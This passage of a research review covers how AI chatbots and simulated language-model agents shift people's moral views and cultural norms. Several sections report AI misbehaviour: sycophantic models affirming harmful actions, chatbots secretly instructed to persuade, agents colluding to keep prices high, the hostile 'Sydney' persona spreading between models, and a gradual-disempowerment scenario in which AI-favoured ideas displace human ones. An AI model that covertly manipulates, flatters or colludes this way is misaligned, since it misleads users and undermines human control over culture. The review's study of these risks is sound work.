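They then used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in a trend's slope at a known date. If D falls by 0.01 a month before an update and by 0.03 a month afterwards, the trend has a kink. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually, so a kink on the day of the update suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent significantly downwards at all three updates with enough data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update was weaker, with only two of six measures showing a significant downward bend and one bending upwards (p = 0.06).

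Even a clear kink wouldn't show that the loop caused it, because a new version of the model may differ in abilities and style as well as training data, and people may bring it different tasks. The hypothesis is specifically that later users adopt beliefs the model learned from earlier ones, and the analysis doesn't trace any belief along that path. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

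A further test measured whether a user's diversity fell as the number of updates grew, among the most active 1 per cent of users and controlling for time, language and other differences. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030), and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Neither of those two would pass a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires p below about 0.008.

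In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat has too many expert users and too much automated traffic to represent ordinary chatbot use. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's use of WildChat also changed. Text generation rose from 23 to 55 per cent of tasks, while simple factual questions fell from 32 to 17 per cent. That shift could change the mix of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits, and most of the overall trend came from new users who behaved differently.

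Habit could also explain why diversity falls among heavy users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that WildChat users' prompts become more uniform with experience, and that users reuse text patterns from their first attempts 5 to 50 times more often. These findings concern phrasing more than subject matter, but people who develop habits of phrasing may also come to ask about fewer subjects.

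A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. A company could release a new version of its model to a random half of its users, then compare what the two halves type and, preferably, what they believe. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues propose.

### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Experiments on creative work and writing have tested how AI affects the range of ideas people express, which is one part of the feedback loop. AI-generated ideas are often less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse in all of them, with effects ranging from small (Cohen's d = 0.38) to very large (5.54).

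Using AI can make people's ideas and choices more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants designed toys. Only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, while all of the ideas produced without it were. The review also cites a study of 52,000 chess players who played better with feedback from AI analysis tools, but whose opening moves became more alike.

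The effect is sometimes smaller. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from AI and found that their stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI ideas, but by less than one point on a 100-point scale. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from AI models playing varied characters. The stories became slightly less similar, but the difference was not statistically significant. That study had only 97 writers, but its margins of error exclude effects as large as those Doshi and Hauser found.

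*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports the opposite result in a large online experiment. Participants who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse pool of ideas than those who saw none. The AI's role also seems to matter. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an AI that asked questions broadened people's ideas. An AI that made suggestions narrowed them when people thought of new uses for objects, but not when they invented products.

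In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring opinions. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. About half of these used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were as varied as the control group's. Heavy users' essays were more alike, and the share that took a neutral position was 69 per cent higher than in the control group. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

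The experiment randomly assigned who could use the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, which could explain some of the neutral essays. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which three models revised 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The models shifted the essays towards support for the cars, and sometimes changed a conclusion when asked only to correct grammar. Students who revised their own essays made smaller changes in many different directions.

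A neutral essay doesn't show that its writer has become neutral. But it may still contribute to the feedback loop even if the writer's opinion stays the same, because other people read it and future models may train on it. *Technohybridism* points out that the effect on readers doesn't require any retraining.

Most studies of this kind cover only single sessions, but a little evidence suggests that AI's effect on people's ideas can outlast its use. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen a model's strategies for generating ideas produced ideas that were more alike than other people's after they lost access to it. Their ideas had been no more alike than other people's while they were seeing the strategies.

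Evidence suggests that people's political opinions change after they talk with language models, but that the two parties' views don't move closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's views before and after 4,088 conversations with language models. On US political issues, individual views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same (+0.03). In earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed issues with one another, the gap shrank by 0.31. Views could still have become more alike within each party, since the gap compares only the two parties' averages.

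## Simulated societies of language-model agents

In most models of moral change, the simulated people follow rules that a researcher wrote in advance. A conformist copies the majority and a cheat always cheats, but neither can give a reason or hear from a neighbour that someone is a liar. Language models can do both, so some researchers now use them instead of fixed rules. The researchers give the model a written description of each agent's situation, often with a character to play and a record of what has happened to the agent, and the model replies with a message or a move.

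*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that older models had to leave out how people think, including how they work out whom to trust. The drawback of using language models instead is that nobody can read their decision rules. Galan and Izquierdo could trace why Axelrod's norm collapsed, but a language model's choices depend on billions of numbers and on the wording of its instructions. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that researchers had not done enough to check their simulations against reality. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that language models make this old weakness of agent-based modelling worse.

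### Conventions and hidden biases

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game, much like the one in which committed minorities of people overturned a convention. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five games but aren't told that they belong to a group.

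Populations of all four models in the study settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents' behavior largely explains this, since they nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure, and a simple rule-based model produces a similar curve.

More surprisingly, agents running on Meta's Llama-3.1 adopted M as their convention more often than Q. They picked M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first choice, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, and their second choices were balanced too. But agents that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third choice, M's share had reached 56 per cent, and successful matches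 then reinforced its lead. A developer testing agents one at a time for an initial preference would not have detected this bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the rejected letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama-2 (16 in 24). Favoured letters were harder to overturn than unfavoured ones, and Llama-3.1 populations abandoned an unfavoured letter without any committed agents. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama-3 populations were larger and their agents had shorter memories. Even so, the quarter that was enough in groups of people clearly does not predict the share needed in groups of language models.

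Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data includes writing about coordination games, so the models may only be reproducing a familiar outcome. When they showed the instructions to a model, it identified the type of game and predicted rapid agreement. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked took the game to involve a single partner. For a two-player game, a model would advise sticking to the first letter that worked. If the agents had done so, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. Memorisation also can't explain why a few committed agents could overturn the consensus.

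This is convincing about the biases and tipping points, which differed from model to model. It matters less for agreement itself, because almost any agents that repeat their successes and copy their partners after a failure would reach agreement. Ashery and colleagues also concede that the objection may hold for other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When the researchers asked models how they had played this game, most answered that they had relied on published research.

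### Cooperation across generations

An agent gives up nothing by adopting a letter, but many moral norms require a sacrifice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether a norm of generosity could develop among 12 agents that each start with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one agent in a pair chooses how much to give up, and the other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so no agent can repay a gift directly. Donors can see what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

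After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. It runs for ten generations in all. Average wealth would end at 30,720 units if every agent gave away everything in every round, and would stay at 10 if no agent gave anything.

Across five runs for each model, average wealth rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o and changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A typical Claude strategy opened with a gift of 40 per cent in the first generation and 62 per cent in the tenth. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

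Whether cooperation developed among Claude agents also depended on how much the first generation gave. The first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where cooperation did not develop, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three where it did. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving must pass a threshold, as in the stag hunt, although five runs are too few to establish this.

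In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents became richer on average, though they punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. Either the threat of punishment was enough to produce this gain, or the gain was partly luck, since Claude's results varied widely between runs both with and without punishment.

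### Which moral types survive

Zhou and colleagues built a larger world where GPT-5-mini agents live as hunter-gatherers. The agents can collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Hunting is safer and more successful in groups. Each run starts with two agents of each of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, reciprocal agents help those who return the favour, kin-focused agents help only their relatives, and selfish agents have children but don't look after them. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one agent of a given type was alive after 80 steps. Several types could survive the same run.

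| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from other agents' help and spent what they had left on their own families. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself.

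Many of the other results depend on what Zhou and colleagues call the cost of moral judgment, which includes the time it takes to work out whom to trust and the risk of turning away an ally by mistake. When agents couldn't see one another's types, reciprocal agents sometimes refused to work with cooperative strangers they mistook for selfish ones. Universal agents didn't have to decide whom to trust, and they quickly earned a good reputation because they harmed nobody. When agents had one round of talk instead of two before acting, kin-focused agents often received no firm promise of help and stayed out of joint hunts. Selfish agents also attacked each other when food was scarce, because each saw the other as a rival.

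Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable and that selfishness did badly in every setting. The table only partly supports this, since reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones in the main setting. The largest contrast is that kin-focused agents survived six of eight runs with plentiful food and none of four with scarce food. Even this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). The success of kin-focused agents in the main setting is better supported, because it also appeared with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

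The agents' morals never change in this world. Each founder gets its type from its instructions, and children inherit their parents' type exactly. The simulation therefore shows which dispositions might outlast others, as the older payoff models do, but it can't show how anyone's moral views change.

### Learning from a role model

In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their values. Seven followers, all running on GPT-4o, live for 30 days alongside a generous leader called Elder Yuri. Every evening they read a digest of what everyone did and adjust how much they value each of six actions. Their moral score, which can range from −4 to 4, is the value they place on forming alliances and sharing food minus the value they place on exploitation and robbery.

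Over three runs, the average score of followers with selfish instructions rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five, almost matching the cooperative followers' final 0.90. In another experiment, the leader, Yuri, turned to robbery on day 15. Both groups' scores fell sharply, then the cooperative followers recovered while the selfish ones kept falling. When a rival leader, Warlord Korg, preached power from the start, both groups ended up less cooperative than with Yuri alone.

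The design made imitation likely. The followers' instructions present Yuri as someone to look up to, and their evening routine includes comparing their actions with his. He also starts with 396 health points, while they have 24.

To find out why the followers copied Yuri, Liao and colleagues changed one thing at a time. In one version Yuri's generosity always failed, in another the followers learned that they could never match his success, and in a third they skipped the evening reflection. Selfish followers improved less in all three versions than with the ordinary Yuri, and hardly at all in one. According to the paper's text, that was the version in which Yuri failed, which would suggest that followers copy success more than status. But the published table lists the same numbers under a different version, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Cooperative followers' scores rose by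 at least 1.2 points in each version, about twice as much as with the ordinary Yuri, so much of the change in this world doesn't depend on the features that the researchers removed.

### Debate between models

Models can also change one another's verdicts by arguing. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, selected because human commenters had disagreed most about them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs for up to four rounds about who was to blame.

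When both models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53 to 66 per cent of the dilemmas, depending on the pair, and never agreed on 9 to 17 per cent. To see whether the models also came to share reasons, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the similarity of two explanations as the number of values found in both divided by the number found in either. If each explanation has five values and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

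In debates that began with disagreement, value similarity rose by 30 to 60 per cent when the models eventually agreed and by 6 to 17 per cent when they didn't. Shared values may have led the models to agree on blame, but the agreement could also have come first. A model that switches to its opponent's verdict has to justify it, and the simplest way is to repeat the opponent's reasons, which may raise value similarity.

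The order of speaking had a large effect. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, compared with only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 went first. The two models agreed 66 per cent of the time when they answered independently, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

How readily GPT-4.1 changed its verdict depended on the procedure. When the models answered at the same time, it changed its initial verdict on at most 3 per cent of dilemmas, while the other two changed theirs on 28 to 41 per cent. When it answered second, it usually adopted the first model's verdict. The order also mattered in three-way debates. If GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer of blame in more than 70 per cent of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude answered second. A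 company that uses several models to settle complaints could therefore change who gets the blame by changing the order in which the models answer.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

Researchers who want to learn about human societies from these simulations have to show that the agents behave like people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that a simulation can produce plausible conversation and still get the overall outcome wrong.

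Simulated people are often too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it among simulated people than among real ones. This is a serious flaw for research on consensus, because a simulation with too little variety can predict a consensus that the real population would never reach. In Hegselmann and Krause's simulation, a reach of 0.15 left two camps, but everyone would have agreed if they had all started between 0.4 and 0.6.

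*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether agents could take on the values of real people and keep them. The study based 1,238 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey, giving each character a respondent's age, country, religion, job and other details. Each character also had the respondent's position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. The characters held 3,895 conversations about topics such as the retirement age and AI in recruitment, and carried a summary of each conversation into the next. A separate model classified the values they expressed.

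On the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o characters drifted from the values they had shown in their first two conversations, compared with 3.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.4 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. These low rates are not enough to show that the simulation worked well, because most characters did not start with the values they were assigned. In those first two conversations, only 44 per cent of GPT-4o characters, 45 per cent of Gemini characters and 32 per cent of Gemma characters clearly expressed their assigned values.

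These errors changed the make-up of the whole population. Ten per cent of the original profiles combined traditional and survival values, but by the end of the simulations 18 per cent of GPT-4o characters, 37 per cent of Gemini characters and 39 per cent of Gemma characters did. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20 per cent to 13, 8 and 7 per cent respectively. Since few characters drifted, most of this distortion must have been there from the start. It removed many of the moderates, who keep opposing camps in contact in the bounded-confidence models.

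In a smaller test with 82 characters, Atif and colleagues left out the biographical details and kept only the assigned values. The share of faithful characters rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini, so describing a person in more detail seems to have made the imitation worse. Characters instructed to be persuasive were also much more likely to abandon their assigned values. Atif and colleagues treat all these percentages as approximate, because they depend on how a model interpreted each conversation.

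Another problem is that the models were trained on text about the theories that researchers use them to test. Zhou and colleagues note that their results fit earlier work on cooperation and Singer's idea of an expanding moral circle, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5-mini's training included Singer's ideas. Training can't fully explain the results, since they also depend on the food supply and hunting rules, which the researchers set. But a model trained on text that says reciprocity works may well cooperate more readily with agents labelled "reciprocal".

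A fairer test would be to predict survey results that don't exist yet. A simulation could start from respondents in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and forecast how people in their countries will answer the eighth. If its forecasts were more accurate than a simple extension of past trends, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions that no survey has included.

### Agents as a population of their own

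Many of these problems disappear if the simulations are about AI agents rather than people. Ashery and colleagues say that their agents are not proxies for humans. Vallinder and Hughes treat their generations as a simplified picture of companies releasing new models and users replacing agents that have done badly. It is then useful to know that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o behave differently, because people may use either to negotiate on their behalf.

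Norms among agents can affect people who never use agents. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of an agent that books tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute. If this became normal, restaurants and other diners would suffer. Cooperation between agents can also be harmful, for example if the agents of competing firms learn to keep prices high.

The experiments differ from real use in important ways. Both studies filled each population with copies of a single model, whereas in practice agents from different companies will meet. The researchers also decided what counted as success, and nobody in the simulated societies could correct an agent or stop using it, as a real user can.

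### Whether culture made by AI would still serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if AI systems took over much of the work of making and spreading culture. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI seizes power.

One argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an idea that ruined its community usually disappeared along with it. This check on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume a large share of culture. An idea could then spread because AI systems can easily understand and reproduce it, or because it benefits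 them, regardless of its effect on people.

An idea that AI systems favour could displace one that people prefer even if AI systems do less than half of the copying. Suppose people copy one idea 10 per cent more often than its rival, while AI systems copy the rival 30 per cent more often. The idea people prefer then gains ground only if people do more than three quarters of the copying.

AI could also speed up cultural change. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. If AI systems can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory or an extreme moral doctrine, the most effective ones may spread before people learn to resist them.

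A pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text. An early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But humans have so far affected how well the pattern survives. Sydney spread at first because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually modify their models to suppress it.

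Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which produce remarkable art with modern tools but remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand much of the culture that affects their lives, or that culture harms them.

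*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how human values could begin to change through ordinary work. Teams of people and AI may produce more than people working alone, and their output may express values that people alone would not have expressed. Competition could then spread those values even if nobody prefers them.

People might not object to cultural disempowerment, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls it "self-concealing" for this reason. Unlike someone who loses a job, someone whose values have slowly changed may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and may be content with the new values. The change would probably be less hidden than this suggests, because culture doesn't change everywhere at once. Older people, neighbouring countries and old books would preserve the earlier values, and some people would notice the difference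 and complain.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that in scenarios such as this one, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether organised opposition would grow faster than the power of the companies it opposes.

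In the payoff models, norms that benefit nobody can survive for a very long time, so the protection that AI is supposed to weaken may never have been strong. If so, people have less to lose than the argument suggests. But even weak protection puts some limit on harm. A doctrine that led all its followers to their deaths could not outlast them unless AI systems kept spreading it.

Losing influence is also hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that deciding which forms of influence matter is a moral judgment. Suppose a woman reads an AI-written case against eating meat, checks its claims, argues about it with her family and becomes a vegetarian. AI has helped change her values, but people could reasonably disagree about whether she now has less control over them.

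## Experiments on how AI conversations change moral judgments

Language-model agents easily change one another's verdicts, but that doesn't show how people respond when an AI disagrees with them. Researchers have studied this by having people discuss moral cases with a chatbot and comparing their judgments before and after. A conversation of a few minutes can change a moral judgment, but how long the change lasts and whether it extends to other cases are much less certain.

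### Chatbots told to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same event again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

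Among 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. About two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of events they hadn't discussed stayed at about 5.4 throughout. The further movement over the two weeks was well within what chance could produce (p > 0.999), although the paper describes the effects as growing.

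The paper also reports a very large Cohen's d (the shift divided by a standard deviation) of 0.74 to 1.58 right after the chats, but these figures seem to be the standard deviations themselves. The published means and p-values imply effects that are still substantial for five-minute chats, with a d of about 0.54 for the shift towards leniency and 0.79 for the shift towards strictness, then 0.51 and 0.65 after two weeks.

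A bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift without persuasion. Someone who gives an event an 8, partly on a whim, will probably rate it lower next time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the middle, though not necessarily as far from it. The immediate effect remained significant in both directions (p = 0.008 for strictness and 0.045 for leniency). But by the follow-up, high control ratings had also fallen significantly, so part of the two-week shift towards leniency would probably have happened without persuasion. The control chats also didn't discuss the events, so any discussion that made people see both sides might have moved their ratings in the same way.

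Views on punishment changed less clearly. They moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the chats, but this overall effect was gone two weeks later. However, when the chatbot had argued for strictness, punishment ratings were significantly higher at the two-week follow-up, though not right after the chats.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured moral judgment more broadly than by verdicts on single events. They built two chatbots on the GPT-4o model. One argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and, after each discussion, judged whether the act in question was appropriate.

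In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. This gives each person separate utilitarian (U) and deontological (D) scores:

U = share of acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

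Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. A person can therefore become more utilitarian without becoming less attached to rules.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The deontological chatbot raised people's standardized deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60. Two weeks later the score was 0.37, so 72 per cent of the increase remained. The utilitarian chatbot raised the standardized utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60, and two weeks later it was 0.44, so 81 per cent of the increase remained. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other score.

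Lyu and colleagues conclude that the first effect fades while the second is stable, because only the first effect's decline was statistically significant. But the two declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16), and the fact that only one was significant doesn't show that they differ. All three rounds also used the same dilemmas, so people may have remembered their verdicts without having adopted a principle.

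The second experiment addresses that worry by ending with questions the chatbots had never discussed. Its 274 American participants included a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot raised the deontological score (d = 0.77 compared with the control group), and through that score it lowered support for 10 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian score almost as much (d = 0.67) but had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

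Lyu and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry. Two people who care only about consequences can still disagree about what a gun law would do, whereas someone anxious not to break a moral rule may find it safer to leave the law alone. The policies that lost support weren't all from one side of politics. But the survey presented them all as new, so we can't tell whether participants disliked change or disliked these particular policies. Asking half the participants about repealing the same laws would separate the two explanations.

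These policy results are also indirect effects. Each is the chatbot's effect on the deontological score multiplied by the association between that score and support for the policy. Only the chatbot was randomly assigned. Scores still varied within each group, and people with high scores may oppose a policy for other reasons, such as religion. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even if average support is similar in the two groups.

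### Advice without reasons

In both experiments, the chatbots argued their case at length, but people may not need arguments to change their judgments. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice. Users' judgments followed the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

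In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) looked for the reason in three British studies of everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o but attributed either to the model or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

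In the second study, with 490 people, half the participants spent the early rounds with a model that gave useless advice, to lower their opinion of it. When one of them asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. These participants rated the model much worse, but when it then offered sensible-sounding advice on the laptop, they followed it about as much as the other participants did.

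In the third study, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got ordinary reasons, a second got a neutral summary of the dilemma with no reasons, and a third got absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with ordinary reasons, which was not significantly different from the shift without reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness, which Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement could have happened without it.

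They conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, defer to it. A larger experiment by Krügel's group, *Justification optional*, supports this. Its 1,269 participants were no more willing to accept advice when it came with reasons than when it didn't, whether they thought a chatbot or a person had given it.

This counts against the theory that moral opinion moves because one side has better arguments. If a recommendation works about as well without its reasons, an AI could move people towards the side with the weaker case just as easily, and the direction would depend on who shaped the recommendations. Jansson and Strimling's experiment still gives the theory some support. Arguments from loyalty and authority moved conservatives but not liberals, so readers were clearly responding to content. Perhaps people weigh reasons on same-sex marriage, where they already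 have a view to defend, but don't make the effort for a question about a stranger's laptop.

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable if its advice is good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 judges, who included scholars and clergy, found the two equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. But in Landes and colleagues' second study, people deferred just as much to an adviser they had good reason to think was bad.

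### Influence that nobody intended

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use than one in which an assistant is secretly instructed to change people's minds. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before giving advice, a quarter of the participants talked with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, all instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

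Participants then filled in a standard questionnaire on values, which Rahman and colleagues scored for personal focus (ambition, pleasure, independence) against social focus (tradition, security, care for others). All three models moved people towards personal focus, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the summary did on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of this shift came from people rating success and power as more important, and their ratings of care for others hardly fell.

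The difference had disappeared by the next task, which involved a new dilemma and no AI. The estimates were between −0.06 and +0.08, but each had a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting shift. The cause of the original shift is also unclear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and thinking longer about a dilemma may by itself bring personal interests to mind.

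The study also looked for a loss of diversity in people's values. People's rankings of their values did not become more alike. At the last measurement, people who had talked with a model varied less than the comparison group in how strongly they favoured some values over others. However, this difference appeared only after they had stopped using the AI, and part of it came from increased variation in the comparison group.

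AI can also influence people's attitudes when they ask only for help with writing. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants wrote with an assistant that researchers had deliberately biased towards one side of a debate. Afterwards, participants' own attitudes leaned the same way. Most didn't notice, and warnings didn't help. An interactive assistant had more effect than the same suggestions shown as plain text.

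Sycophancy, by contrast, strengthens whatever view the user brings. Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, cite a study in which eleven models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. If two friends each consulted such a model about their quarrel, they would disagree more about who was to blame, and both would be less likely to apologize.

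People may carry habits from their dealings with AI into their dealings with one another. Gu and colleagues call this "norm leakage" and summarize several experiments on it. Tey and colleagues had 1,261 participants work with the same GPT-4 model, which some believed was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI gave it more demanding orders and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Harrell and Traeger had 4,171 people play economic games, and those who had met uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. The second result may have little to do with AI, since people who have met uncooperative humans might do the same. Both experiments measured effects soon after the exchange, and Gu and colleagues say it is unknown how long they last.

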